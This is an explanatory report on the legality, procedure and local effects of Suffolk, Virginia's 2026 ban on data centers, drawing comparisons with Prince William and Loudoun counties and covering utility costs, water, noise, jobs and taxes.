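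Old approvals can also complicate a moratorium. In another case before the Supreme Court of Virginia, a developer named Etheridge relied on a 1988 rezoning after the zoning administrator decided that the rest of the property could hold only an office or commerce park. The trial court found that the rezoning was a qualifying act and that Etheridge had spent substantial funds on the project. An owner of industrial land in Suffolk might make a similar argument, but a years-old rezoning for warehouses would be a weak basis for claiming a right to build a data center, because the act has to allow the specific project.

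Probably nobody has a vested right to build a data center in Suffolk, since there is no sign that the city approved one before October. Loudoun is in a harder position because it exempted 23 centers. An owner who has an approved site plan and has spent heavily on construction probably has a vested right, whatever the board decides. An owner with only a pending application may have just the county's exemption, and the board might find that easier to withdraw.

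Matthews's subdivision shows how much timing can matter. Greene County approved his preliminary plat on 26 February 1974, four days before it adopted the interim ordinance, and he then spent almost $14,000 preparing the final plat. Under today's statute, that approval could count toward a vested right. But Matthews might have had a harder time showing good faith, because the county administrator testified to having warned him that the new zoning could affect his plans.

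Under the statute, a locality may let an existing use that no longer fits the zoning continue, as long as the owner doesn't abandon it for more than two years, and may require any enlargement to follow the new rules. If a small data center already operates in Suffolk, its owner could probably keep running it but might have to wait to expand.

### Ordinary zoning or a moratorium under another name

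If the October text prohibits data centers as a use, as the council requested in June, the city has a good argument that the ban is ordinary zoning. Staff can still accept and review site plans, and they would reject one for a data center because the use isn't allowed, just as they would reject one for a factory in a residential district. Even in *Horne*, the court distinguished Fairfax's freeze from cases in other states where a locality had temporarily rezoned land without freezing development. Suffolk's landowners also lose less than Fairfax's did, because Suffolk's old ordinance already presumed that unlisted uses were prohibited.

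The lack of an end date doesn't weaken this argument. Zoning rules normally don't expire, and under *Matthews* it wouldn't matter if this one did.

A developer would reply that the court judges an ordinance by what it does, not by its title. Fairfax had called its freeze a zoning ordinance, and the justices concluded that the disputed parts weren't zoning. Suffolk's leaders have described their ban as a pause on considering applications, and Fairfax might have described its freeze the same way. The objection is weak if Suffolk only changed its list of allowed uses. Greene County also wanted to hold development back while it wrote better rules, and the court said this purpose didn't invalidate the ordinance. But if Suffolk's ordinance also requires staff to refuse site plans, that part could well be invalid under *Horne*.

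It is less clear whether a city may prohibit a use everywhere. The statute grants the power to prohibit uses "in each district", which could mean in every district at once, or only in some districts while the use is allowed in others. Lindley told Chesapeake that the city can regulate where and how companies build data centers but can't simply prohibit a use that Virginia law otherwise allows. Lloyd disagrees, pointing out that the town of Warrenton banned data centers in 2025 and apparently hadn't faced a legal challenge a year later. The lack of a challenge is weak evidence because, as Lloyd himself says, a developer would sooner look for another site than fight an uncertain lawsuit. The question matters most for permanent bans, but it also applies to some extent to a temporary ban with no end date.

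The more serious risk for Suffolk is that a court would apply the reasoning that defeated Greene County. If the city decides in 2027 to allow data centers in its M-2 industrial district with a conditional use permit, a developer it turned away in 2026 could argue that the land hadn't changed, so M-2 was just as suitable then and the total ban was arbitrary. Suffolk could answer that in 2026 it lacked standards for noise, water and electricity and needed time to write them. Greene County had needed time too, and that didn't save its ordinance. But Greene County had restricted nearly every kind of development outside its one town, while Suffolk has banned a single use and left owners free to build whatever else the zoning allows. The developer would also carry the burden of proof, and a court would have to uphold the ban if its reasonableness were fairly debatable.

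Suffolk would probably win that argument today. Its case will weaken if the drafting stalls, because it would then be defending what amounts to a permanent ban with reasons that only support a temporary one. Regular progress on the rules and a record of what the planners have studied would help the city more than an expiry date. Requiring a conditional use permit everywhere, as Chesapeake did in August, would have avoided most of this legal risk.

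No legal challenge to Suffolk's ban is known, and nobody may be able to bring one yet. The court noted in *Matthews* that a landowner who claims a zoning rule is invalid for a particular property must first try every remedy the locality offers, and no company is known to have applied to build a data center in Suffolk.

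## From first briefing to final vote

Suffolk's council first discussed data center rules on 6 May 2026 and banned data centers on 21 October, 168 days later. The zoning text did not change in between, although some accounts published over the summer described a ban already in force.

Before a Virginia city can change its zoning text, the council must send the change to the planning commission, the commission and the council must each hold a public hearing, and the city must advertise both hearings in a newspaper. A mistake at any of these steps can undo the decision. In March 2026, Prince William County, in Northern Virginia, lost its approvals for what developers had called the world's largest data center campus because of mistakes with its newspaper notices.

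| Date in 2026 | What happened in Suffolk | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Planning director Kevin Wyne briefed the council | None required |
| Early June, probably the 3rd | Councilmember John Rector called for a pause | None yet |
| 17 June | The council asked the planning commission for an amendment prohibiting data centers | Starting the amendment and referring it |
| Mid-September, probably the 15th | The commission took up the amendment | Commission's hearing and recommendation |
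| 21 October | The council voted 8-0 | Council's hearing and adoption |

### Starting the amendment

No law required the May briefing. At that point the city planned only to write permanent rules, and council members were pleased to be starting before a developer came forward, WHRO reported. Rector expected the rules to change over time, saying, "We may not get it 100% right the first time around." In June he called for a pause, which added a second, faster project to ban data centers temporarily while the city drafted the permanent rules.

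The formal process began on 17 June. Section 15.2-2286 of the Code of Virginia lets a council start a zoning amendment by resolution and a planning commission start one by motion. The resolution or motion must state the public purpose of the change. Mayor Mike Duman gave several purposes aloud before the vote, but readers would need the text of the resolution to confirm that it met this requirement.

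The council could not have enacted the ban that night, even unanimously. Section 15.2-2285 of the Code of Virginia, *Preparation and adoption of zoning ordinance and map and amendments thereto; appeal*, bars a council from amending its zoning ordinance until it has referred the proposal to the planning commission for a recommendation. The commission then has 100 days from its first meeting after the referral to report. If it misses that deadline, the law treats the commission as having approved the proposal, so it can delay a proposal but can't block it by doing nothing.

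Suffolk's commission had met on 16 June, one day before the council's request, according to Govly. The 100 days therefore began at a later meeting. If that meeting was on 21 July, the third Tuesday of the month, the commission had until 29 October.

The council asked the commission to draft an amendment, but the 100-day rule is written for an amendment that already exists. A challenger could argue that the council never referred the actual wording to the commission. That argument looks weak, because the same section requires a commission to prepare zoning rules when the council tells it to, and the commission took up the proposal before the council voted on it.

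### Two hearings, four notices

McNamara reported the commission's action on Wednesday 16 September, under a headline saying Suffolk was "one step closer" to a ban. The hearing was probably the day before, since the commission's June and August meetings both fell on the third Tuesday. The headline suggests that the commission recommended the ban, but it only advises the council, so its vote margin has no legal effect. In 2023, Prince William County's planning commission recommended against the data center campus, and the county board approved it anyway.

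Each body normally holds its own hearing, so any zoning text amendment involves at least two, according to Albemarle County's handbook on land use law. The notice rules are in section 15.2-2204 of the Code of Virginia, *Advertisement of plans, ordinances, etc.; joint public hearings*. The city must publish a notice twice in a newspaper that circulates locally. The first may appear no more than 28 days before the meeting, and the second must appear at least five days before. Both must list the time and place of the hearing and where people can read the proposed text.

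For a council meeting on 21 October, the first notice could run no earlier than 23 September and the second no later than 16 October. For a commission hearing on 15 September, those dates were 18 August and 10 September. The law lets a city advertise both hearings together. But if the commission met on 15 September, the hearings were 36 days apart, too far for one pair of notices to cover both, so Suffolk needed four notices.

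Those newspaper notices mattered more than usual because the city didn't have to mail letters to landowners. A locality must do that only when it changes the zoning map, or changes the zoning text in a way that reduces how many homes landowners may build. A ban on data centers does neither, so an owner of industrial land who missed the notices might not have heard about the hearing.

After its hearing, a council may correct or change the proposal without starting over, but it can't zone land for a more intensive use than the published documents showed unless it advertises and holds another hearing. If Suffolk's council had decided that night to allow small data centers in industrial districts, for instance, it might well have needed a second hearing.

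None of this explains why the city took 126 days to get from the June request to the October vote. About 90 of those days came before the commission's hearing and 36 after it. State law lets the commission and the council hold a joint hearing and requires only the council's notices, so a city with a completed text could lawfully finish in a few weeks. Even with separate hearings, Suffolk could perhaps have voted in August. The slower schedule gave the city more time to get the wording right, but it also left the warehouse provisions open all summer.

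### What bound an applicant in the meantime

The June vote did not change the Unified Development Ordinance, so its effect on a developer depended on whether the project needed the council's approval.

A company that needed a rezoning or a conditional use permit would have had to wait. The state's deadline for deciding such applications is 12 months, as Chesapeake's city attorney noted in WTKR's *Chesapeake City Council votes to pause any data center decisions*, so an application filed on the day of Suffolk's June request would not have been due for a decision until June 2027. For these applications, the council could do what Duman said and not consider data centers.

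It couldn't do the same with a by-right project. If a company had asked in July to have its data center treated as a warehouse, the zoning administrator would have had to answer under the existing ordinance. The council's request to the planning commission for a ban wasn't a lawful reason to refuse, because a request isn't a zoning rule.

A company that got a yes would then have had to secure a vested right before 21 October. It might have struggled to show good faith, because it would have filed after the city publicly asked for a ban. No company is known to have tried, which was due to luck as much as planning. A city that expects an application soon would take a real risk by announcing a ban four months before adopting it.

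Two accounts published that summer gave the impression that Suffolk had already adopted the pause. *Moratorium Now! Time to Put the Brakes on New Data Center Development* (Bonds and Singh, 2026), an opinion piece published on 19 August, said that Suffolk had "enacted" a pause earlier that summer, when the commission's hearing was still about four weeks away and the council's vote two months away. The July account by News From The States was similarly misleading, reporting that Suffolk's leaders were already pausing new applications.

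The mistake is easy to understand because WHRO reported in the summary of its June story that the council wouldn't consider applications until planners had finished their rules, and mentioned only in the text below that the council would still have to approve the amendment.

### How Prince William County lost the Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway was a plan for 37 data centers and 14 electrical substations on more than 2,000 acres of western Prince William County, near the Manassas battlefield. The land was zoned for agriculture, so the developers applied for three rezonings to allow more than 20 million square feet of buildings. The board of supervisors scheduled a hearing on all three for 12 December 2023.

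State law then set tighter timing rules for public notices than it does now. The county had to publish two notices at least six days apart, the first no more than 14 days before the meeting and the second at least five days before it. The board planned to advertise in *The Washington Post* on 28 November and 5 December, which would have met these rules.

The plan failed because the board's clerk didn't answer an email from the *Post*. Broadband Breakfast's *Yearslong Data Center Dispute Heads to Virginia Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the clerk sent the *Post* the advertisement and the dates shortly after noon on 20 November. About two hours later the *Post* quoted a price of $7,509.48 and asked the clerk to confirm by 3 p.m. the next day. No notice ran on 28 November, and notices ran instead on 2, 5 and 9 December.

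No pair of those dates met the rules. The notices of 2 and 5 December were only three days apart. Those of 2 and 9 December were far enough apart, but the later one ran only three days before the hearing. The first two notices were also defective because they referred people to proposed ordinances that, the trial court found, weren't available to the public until 7 December.

The board went ahead and approved the rezonings 4-3, with one abstention, on the afternoon of 13 December, 27 hours after the meeting began. It had heard 17 hours of public comment. Two groups of landowners sued, one led by the Oak Valley Homeowners Association. Judge Kimberly Irving ruled for the Oak Valley group and invalidated the rezonings. Tracy Hudson, another judge of the same court, dismissed the other group's suit.

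On 31 March 2026, a unanimous three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals of Virginia ruled for the landowners in both cases. *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio* (Boleman, 2026) gives the fullest account of Judge Stuart Raphael's opinion. "Void ab initio" means void from the beginning, as though the board had never voted.

The county relied on a clause that protects a locality if it requests publication of a notice correctly and on time but the newspaper fails to publish it. The county argued that the notice's absence from the *Post* was enough to count as such a failure. Raphael read the clause as requiring some fault by the newspaper, and the trial court had found the clerk at fault. He also rejected the argument that a notice need only say where the text will eventually be available. He wrote that this reading would let a board hold back a proposed ordinance until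 the day before the meeting.

The harder issue was whether any of this had done harm. The landowners knew about the hearing, and some had taken part. State law bars people who had actual notice, or who participated, from complaining that they never received written notice, but the court held that this rule covers only letters to individual owners. Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) explains that newspaper notices protect the whole community, so one participant's knowledge doesn't excuse a failure to tell everyone else.

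The result was arguably harsh, since a missed email undid a decision on tens of billions of dollars of investment after an exceptionally long hearing. But a crowded hearing doesn't show who stayed away, or what the speakers would have said with more than five days to read the proposals. The county could also easily have postponed the hearing. An internal email of 30 November, sent 12 days before the hearing and later obtained by an opposition group, said that staff had done everything properly but that there would "likely be a legal argument". On appeal, the county argued for the first time that a deadline for deciding the applications prevented a delay, but the court found that the deadline had been renewed and was no obstacle.

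The court also required the landowners to show standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue, for each of the three rezonings separately. An owner had to be close to the rezoned land and face a harm that the general public wouldn't share, such as noise, traffic or damage to a well. At least one plaintiff qualified for each rezoning.

On 14 April the county's supervisors voted unanimously not to appeal. Compass, one of the developers, also withdrew from the case. QTS, a data center operator owned by Blackstone, petitioned the Supreme Court of Virginia on 30 April, the last day it could. It called the Court of Appeals ruling "unprecedented" and asked the court to restore its zoning. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group that had also sued, urged the court on 26 May to reject the petition. The court doesn't have to take the case, and it had refused an earlier petition from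 the Oak Valley landowners over the county's 2022 planning decision for the same area. No ruling on QTS's petition is known, so the Court of Appeals decision stands for now.

### The same risk for Suffolk's ban

*Oak Valley* concerned data center approvals, but its reasoning would work equally well against a ban. The notice rules cover "any plan, ordinance or amendment", and a developer can enforce them as readily as a homeowner.

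The General Assembly eased the timing rules in 2025 by dropping the six-day gap, as Williams Mullen notes, and the first notice may now appear up to 28 days ahead. Prince William's notices of 2 and 5 December would meet today's state timing rules, but they would still fail because the text wasn't available when they were published. For Suffolk, the date the city made its draft available is therefore probably the most important fact to check.

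Anyone who wanted to challenge the October vote over its notices had 30 days to sue, until 20 November. A 2026 change to the Code of Virginia made the 30-day limit for suits over zoning amendments "mandatory and jurisdictional", so courts have no power to hear late ones. No such suit against Suffolk has come to light. A developer turned away next year might argue that a void ordinance can be challenged at any time, but the new wording makes that argument hard to win. A claim that the ban is unreasonable for one particular property would raise different questions.

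If a court voided the ban because of a faulty notice, the city could adopt it again by repeating the steps correctly, but a by-right applicant could move forward in the meantime.

### Checking a text amendment

A resident or official can check a Virginia zoning text amendment using the council's minutes, the newspaper notices and the dated draft. A "no" to any of the first six questions is a reason to consult a lawyer promptly.

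1. Did the council start the amendment by resolution, or the planning commission by motion, and did the document state a public purpose?
2. Did the council refer the proposal to the commission, and did the commission either report or let its 100 days run out?
3. Did two newspaper notices run before each hearing, the first no more than 28 days ahead and the second at least five? If one didn't run, was the newspaper at fault, and did the notice appear in the next available edition?
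4. Did each notice give the time and place of the hearing and say where to read the text, and could people read it there on the day the first notice ran?
5. Did the commission and the council each hold a hearing, or hold one jointly, and did the locality also follow any extra notice rules in its own ordinance?
6. Does the adopted text match the advertised one, or at least allow nothing more intensive?
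7. How many days have passed since the vote? After 30, it is probably too late to sue over any of the above.

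## Weighing electricity, water, noise and tax revenue

While the ban lasts, Suffolk's planners have to find out how much electricity and water a data center would use, how much noise it would make, and how much tax revenue it would bring in. The best baseline for Virginia is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which studies state policy for the General Assembly. JLARC staff interviewed companies, residents and local officials, collected water records from utilities, and hired consultants to model the electric grid and the economy.

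JLARC concluded that data centers help Virginia's economy, mostly during construction, and that their demand for electricity will probably raise other customers' bills. It found that most centers use modest amounts of water and draw no noise complaints, but some use much more water and some do draw complaints.

Much of the study's data came from 2023. State agencies have since published figures that weaken two of its more reassuring findings: that data centers pay their full share of electricity costs, and that their water use is sustainable.

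### How data centers affect other customers' electricity bills

A 100-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 80,000 homes, according to *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, a paper on water planning. Suffolk has about 105,000 residents, so one that size would use more electricity than all the city's homes combined.

Serving a customer that large can raise other people's bills. The utility has to build power plants and transmission lines and recovers the cost from its customers over 20 to 40 years. Data centers pay much of this because they use much of the power, but households pay a share too. If supply can't keep up with demand, energy prices rise for everyone, and a utility that imports more power is more exposed to price spikes. If a data center closes early or never uses all the power it asked for, other customers may have to pay for unneeded equipment.

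JLARC used a model by the energy consultancy E3 to estimate how data centers would affect the bills of households served by Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electric utility. A typical household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. By 2040, data center demand would add $33 to $37 a month if utilities met all of it, and about $14 if they met half, in 2024 dollars. Meeting even half would be difficult, because it would take a large new gas plant about every two years for 15 years if the state's clean energy requirements did not apply.

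These estimates assume that regulators keep dividing costs among customers as they did in 2024. They also leave out local distribution costs and some transmission projects, so they aren't a forecast of the whole bill.

In August 2026 Dominion reported that it had added more than 5 gigawatts of contracted data center load since the end of 2025, an increase of about 11 percent, according to Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia's Data Center Boom*. Some of this load may not materialize. When Dominion asked to raise its rates in 2025, state regulators accepted its forecast of spending on data centers only for projects with signed service agreements, or with signed or pending construction authorizations.

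The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) in that case added about $11.24 a month to a typical residential bill in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027. Many members of the public told the commission that the increase was mainly a subsidy for data centers. The commission replied that Dominion also faced rising prices for materials and labor, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to data centers.

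### Do data centers pay their full cost?

In 2024, JLARC found that Dominion's rates divided costs appropriately among its classes of customers. E3 calculated its own division of the costs, which was close to Dominion's. Dominion charged households 55 percent of transmission costs, compared with 53 percent in E3's division, and charged the class containing most data centers 16 percent, compared with 18.

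That class also contained factories and other large businesses. For the 2025 rate case, Dominion recalculated its figures with the largest, steadiest users, mostly data centers, in a separate class. The Virginia State Corporation Commission reported that Dominion earned a 6.28 percent return on serving them and only 3.01 percent on the transmission part, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. Dominion's return on the large customers left in the old class was 20.75 percent overall and 22.41 percent on transmission.

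The old class average combined data centers with other large businesses, which contributed far more to Dominion's returns. Data centers still yielded a positive return, and another method of dividing costs would give different numbers. But the claim that they pay their full cost now needs qualification, especially for transmission.

### The new rate class

From 1 January 2027, Dominion must put its largest steady users in a separate rate class, GS-5. It covers customers whose demand at one site is at least 25 megawatts and whose average use is at least 75 percent of their peak, a ratio known as the load factor.

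New customers in this class must sign 14-year contracts, which can include up to four years of building up to full demand. They must also pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity.

A company that reserved 100 megawatts in Suffolk but used only 40 would pay for transmission and distribution as though it used 85, and for generation as though it used 60. If it closed early, it would owe the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, unless Dominion could reassign the capacity. It would also have to put up $150 million in collateral at the start, or as little as $45 million if it had excellent credit.

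Some long-standing customers, such as the Newport News shipyard, are exempt from parts of this, according to the Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides Dominion’s Rates and Profits Go Up*.

The minimum charges mainly address the risk that a data center leaves other customers with the bill for unused equipment. They don't settle how much operating data centers should pay toward new power plants. The regulators told Dominion to present alternatives at its next rate review, in 2027. The advocacy group Clean Virginia called this a punt in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center was more positive in *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025), which emphasized the stronger financial requirements for the largest users. Both descriptions are fair, since the order addressed the risk of unused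 equipment but postponed the question of power plant costs.

Who should pay for transmission lines is also in dispute. In July 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger's chief energy officer urged the regulators to charge data centers for lines that nobody would have built without them, Data Center Frontier reported.

State regulators set Dominion's rates, and federal regulators oversee how utilities share transmission costs. Suffolk's council has no vote on either, but the city decides where a data center and its substation may go.

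Keeping data centers out of Suffolk would do little to hold down its residents' electricity bills, because a center built in Petersburg instead would draw on the same regional system. JLARC warned that prices in Virginia could rise even if the industry moved to other states on the same multistate grid. Electricity costs are therefore a weak argument for a local ban, and a council worried about them could probably achieve more by taking part in the 2027 rate review.

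### Water use, from typical to extreme

A data center's water use depends heavily on its cooling system. Evaporative systems remove heat by letting water evaporate, so they need regular refills. Other systems recirculate most of their water or use none, but they can use more electricity.

In its June story on Suffolk's ban, WHRO reported that one Prince William County data center averaged 18,000 gallons of water a day. That is close to what an average large office building uses. The state's environmental agency equates 300,000 gallons a month with about 30 households, or 10,000 gallons each. At that rate, the center uses as much water as 55 households. The table applies the same conversion to JLARC's figures for 2023.

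| Water user | Gallons a year | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|
| Prince William center in WHRO's story | 6.6 million | 55 |
| Average large office building | 6.7 million | 56 |
| Level that 11 data center buildings exceeded | 50 million | 417 |
| Data center building with the highest use | 243 million | 2,025 |

Most data center buildings used no more water than the office building, and some used less than one household. The biggest user accounted for a tenth of the industry's total. A city therefore learns little from an average and needs an estimate for each project. The figures are per building, so a campus with several could use several times as much.

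Virginia's data centers used about 2.1 billion gallons of water in 2023, over a third of which was treated wastewater. They accounted for less than half a percent of all water withdrawals in the state. But their share of local water use ranged from 0.2 percent to 21 percent at the six utilities JLARC reviewed, not counting reclaimed water.

Data centers' water use has been hard to track because most of them buy water from local utilities, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *New Requirement for Reporting Data Center Water Use* (2026). Public reports on water use will begin in 2027 under a law passed this spring, according to the Virginia Conservation Network's *Safeguarding Water Supplies*.

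### Suffolk's water

JLARC called the industry's water use sustainable for now but warned that some places have less water to spare, particularly those that depend on groundwater. That warning applies to Suffolk's region. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Groundwater Supply East of Interstate 95* (July 2026) found that the aquifers under eastern Virginia have little capacity for large new withdrawals.

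The agency estimated that users could pump another 360,000 gallons of water a day in the eastern Northern Neck, a peninsula well north of Suffolk, but under 30,000 in some areas near Interstate 95. The biggest user in JLARC's data averaged about 666,000 gallons a day, nearly twice the higher estimate. After modeling hypothetical withdrawals by data centers, the agency concluded that one with evaporative cooling probably couldn't find a reliable groundwater supply anywhere in the region, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (2026).

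A nearby paper mill, west of Suffolk near Franklin, is one of the main causes of the shortage. For decades it pumped so much that groundwater in the area fell below sea level. When the mill closed in 2010, levels rose across much of the region. It reopened in 2012 and now pumps less than before, but the recovery has stalled, and the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality expects levels in the largest aquifer to start falling within five to ten years.

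Opponents of data centers have cited these findings. In *DEQ Report Highlights Major Problems for Eastern Virginia Groundwater Supply*, a statement for the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Sherfinski (2026) warned that the trends could worsen if "unchecked data center development continues". The warning is reasonable, but data centers didn't cause the decline. The agency expects new private household wells alone to add 200,000 to 300,000 gallons a day to withdrawals every year through 2050. Even the low end is 11 times what the Prince William center uses.

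The groundwater findings don't rule out a data center in Suffolk. A data center would probably get its water from the city's utility, which uses lakes as well as wells and buys some water from the city's neighbors. A center with a closed cooling system might hardly affect the supply. But if a center with evaporative cooling took a large part of the city's spare capacity, Suffolk couldn't count on new wells to replace it. The planners need to know how much of the water available under the city's permits and purchase contracts is unused, and how much of that future homes will need.

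A company that wanted its own wells would need a state permit to pump more than 300,000 gallons a month. Even the modest Prince William center would exceed that. The state may also add rules for cooling water. The Virginia General Assembly has published budget language that provides for "Cooling Water Scarcity Areas", with a particular focus on eastern Virginia.

### Noise

JLARC reviewed sound measurements that local staff took near data centers after residents complained. The readings ranged from about 40 to 59 decibels, including traffic and other background noise. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties generally allow 55 or 60 decibels in residential areas, so the centers rarely broke the rules. Much of the measured range is above the 45 decibels that Suffolk allows from solar farms at nearby homes.

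The residents complained mainly that the noise never stopped. They described a hum or drone, like a house air conditioner on an industrial scale, that some could hear indoors. Local noise limits tend to miss part of the problem because most use A-weighted decibels, which emphasize the frequencies people hear as loudest and discount low ones. Data centers emit a lot of low-frequency sound, so a meter can show an acceptable level while neighbors still hear the hum.

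Some residents told JLARC's staff in interviews that the noise gave them migraines, disturbed their sleep or made it hard to concentrate. Their accounts aren't enough to establish how often data centers make people ill. JLARC found that the noise wasn't loud enough to damage hearing.

At least 15 data center sites, about 10 percent of those operating in Virginia, had caused noise complaints. Distance from homes probably explains much of why some sites drew complaints and others didn't. More than 60 percent of data center properties were over 500 feet from land zoned for homes, but 29 percent were within 200 feet, and JLARC expected more to be built near homes as good industrial land ran out.

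Noise is also slow to fix. Residents of the Great Oak neighborhood in Prince William complained to the police in May 2022, and the owner still hadn't satisfied all of them by October 2024. In Loudoun's Brook Haven neighborhood, residents contacted the county in 2021, and the data center's attempted fix wasn't finished until November 2023. People in both places said the noise had decreased.

A newer case in Loudoun shows how a shortage of electricity can lead to noise problems. A Vantage data center in Sterling runs on eight gas turbines because it isn't connected to Dominion's grid. Murph (2026) reports in *Data Center Boom* that Greg Pirio, who lives about 200 yards away, began hearing a high-pitched whine in early 2025. Residents have also complained of fumes, headaches and dry eyes. Vantage says the turbines are temporary and that it has added thicker soundproofing. Residents say nobody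 mentioned an on-site power plant when Vantage presented the project in 2022.

Loudoun's zoning history is also a warning for Suffolk. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator decided that data centers counted as office buildings. Companies could then build them by right in office parks, many of which were near homes. Suffolk's planners feared much the same would happen with warehouses.

But Loudoun's elected board shares the blame for the Sterling center. Vantage first proposed about 354,500 square feet, then asked for a rezoning and a special exception to build 803,000. The county approved the larger version. JLARC found other cases where officials approved data centers near homes or schools, sometimes against their own staff's advice.

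### Jobs

Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers. Around half are contractors, such as electricians and security guards. Pay averages about $100,000 a year. But some distribution centers employ one person per 650 square feet, and at that rate a warehouse of the same size would have about 385 workers. In a city with as many warehouses as Suffolk, using industrial land for a data center instead of a warehouse could mean fewer permanent jobs.

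Construction employs far more people. About 1,500 workers may be on site at the peak, and each building takes 12 to 18 months. An economic model estimates that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year statewide between fiscal 2021 and 2023, including 59,000 from construction. These totals include jobs at suppliers and at shops where workers spend their wages. Most of these jobs will last only if Virginia keeps building data centers, so a city that hosts a single center would get a temporary boost. Some of the workers and suppliers would come from elsewhere.

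### How localities tax servers and buildings

Local tax revenue is the strongest argument for data centers. Virginia localities tax them mainly through a real estate tax on the land and building and a business personal property tax on equipment, including servers. Suffolk's real estate tax rate is $1.06 per $100 of assessed value, down from $1.07, according to WTKR's *Suffolk City Council approves budget with one cent real estate tax rate*.

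The Code of Virginia requires localities to value most business equipment as a percentage of its original cost, and the percentages can differ a lot. Nearby Norfolk uses 40 percent whatever the equipment's age, according to the city's *Business Personal Property*, while Henrico County, near Richmond, has an accelerated schedule for computers, according to its economic development authority. Tax rates also differ. Prince William County's *Tax Rates* lists $4.50 per $100 for computer equipment in data centers, while some other counties have cut their rates to attract the industry. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would bring in $10.8 million over five years in one county and $0.4 million in another.

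Suppose a company in Suffolk installs $150 million of equipment in a building worth $45 million, roughly the ratio of equipment to construction spending that JLARC found. Suppose also that the city values the equipment at 50 percent of its cost in the first year and ten percentage points less each year after that. The building tax below uses Suffolk's actual rate of $1.06. The equipment tax uses Prince William's rate of $4.50 as a stand-in for Suffolk's.

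| Year | Taxable equipment | Equipment tax | Building tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 million | $3.38 million | $0.48 million | $3.85 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $2.70 million | $0.48 million | $3.18 million |
| 3 | $45 million | $2.03 million | $0.48 million | $2.50 million |
| 4 | $30 million | $1.35 million | $0.48 million | $1.83 million |
| 5 | $15 million | $0.68 million | $0.48 million | $1.15 million |

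The city would collect about $12.5 million over five years, four-fifths of it from equipment. The total would change by $2.25 million for every dollar that Suffolk's equipment rate differed from $4.50. Norfolk's flat 40 percent would raise the equipment tax from about $10.1 million to $13.5 million.

Tax revenue would fall by 70 percent between the first year and the fifth, then jump when the company replaced its servers, typically every five years. A city that treated the first year's revenue as permanent would soon have a budget shortfall.

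Suffolk approved a budget of more than $942 million for 2026, according to WHRO's *What to know about Suffolk’s 2026 budget* (2025). The best year in the example would bring in only about 0.4 percent of that. But a $150 million project is small for this industry. A campus with ten times the equipment and building value would bring in ten times the revenue, or more than $38 million in its first year.

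### What other localities did with the money

Data centers provided 31 percent of Loudoun County's revenue in fiscal 2023, JLARC found. They now generate almost half of the county's property tax revenue, and the projection for fiscal 2027 is $1.3 billion, according to Murph. Michael Turner, vice chair of the county board, says Loudoun's taxes are about 25 percent lower than anywhere else in the Washington area.

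Prince William County is perhaps a better comparison for a place that starts attracting data centers later, although its market is far bigger than anything in Hampton Roads. Data centers supplied 7 percent of the county's revenue in fiscal 2023. The county used the money to lower real estate tax rates and build up reserves, and WHRO reported that it gave millions more to schools. Henrico County put data center revenue into a multimillion-dollar affordable housing fund.

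Henrico's choice may be the safer model for a first data center, because the county can slow its contributions to a housing fund if revenue drops, while a lower tax rate is harder to reverse. Revenue can also fall for reasons other than depreciation. Manassas kept reserves partly because data center owners were appealing their assessments, Potomac Local reported.

Data centers also cost localities little in services. Because they employ so few workers, they add less traffic and fewer schoolchildren than a factory or distribution center of the same size. The low job count therefore helps the city's budget, though it is a drawback for residents looking for work.

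### The fight over the state's tax exemption

Since 2010, Virginia has let qualifying data centers buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. A company normally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs, with lower thresholds in distressed areas. JLARC found that the exemption saved the industry $928 million in fiscal 2023. The state gave up $683 million of that, more than nine times the cost of its next-largest development incentive.

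Without the exemption, the $150 million of equipment in the Suffolk example would be subject to a sales tax of at least 6 percent, or $9 million. One percentage point of that is a local tax, so localities lose revenue too. The exemption doesn't affect the property taxes in the table.

Companies told JLARC that the exemption strongly influenced where they built, and most competing states offer a similar one. The companies had an interest in keeping it, but their claim is believable because they spend most of their money on equipment.

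In 2026 Governor Spanberger and Louise Lucas, the Senate's president pro tempore and a fellow Democrat, disagreed over the exemption. Their dispute stalled the state budget and raised fears of a government shutdown. Lawmakers announced a compromise in June, the day after Suffolk's council asked for its ban. According to Data Center Frontier, the final budget kept the exemption, which some legislators had wanted to repeal, and added a state tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity from 1 July. The state will refund any revenue from the tax above $600 million a year.

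A 100-megawatt center running at 75 percent of capacity would pay about $7.2 million a year under the new tax. This makes Virginia less attractive to a company choosing between states. The tax has little direct effect on Suffolk, since it doesn't change what the city can collect on buildings and servers.

### The case against waiting

The industry's best argument is that a pause costs money and that existing rules deal with most of the harm. Delaying the data center in the example by a year would put off about $3.9 million in revenue, and delaying a large campus would put off much more. Companies can also build elsewhere. Petersburg, which allows data centers by right in industrial districts, has four projects on the way, including one worth up to $1.1 billion.

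Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has said that data centers are heavily regulated. In Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026), she cited the finding in JLARC's 2024 study that backup generators contribute little to regional air pollution. The study found that data centers' diesel generators produced under 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides, because owners rarely run them except for tests. JLARC was less sure about the air right next to a large site, and the state is now monitoring that air.

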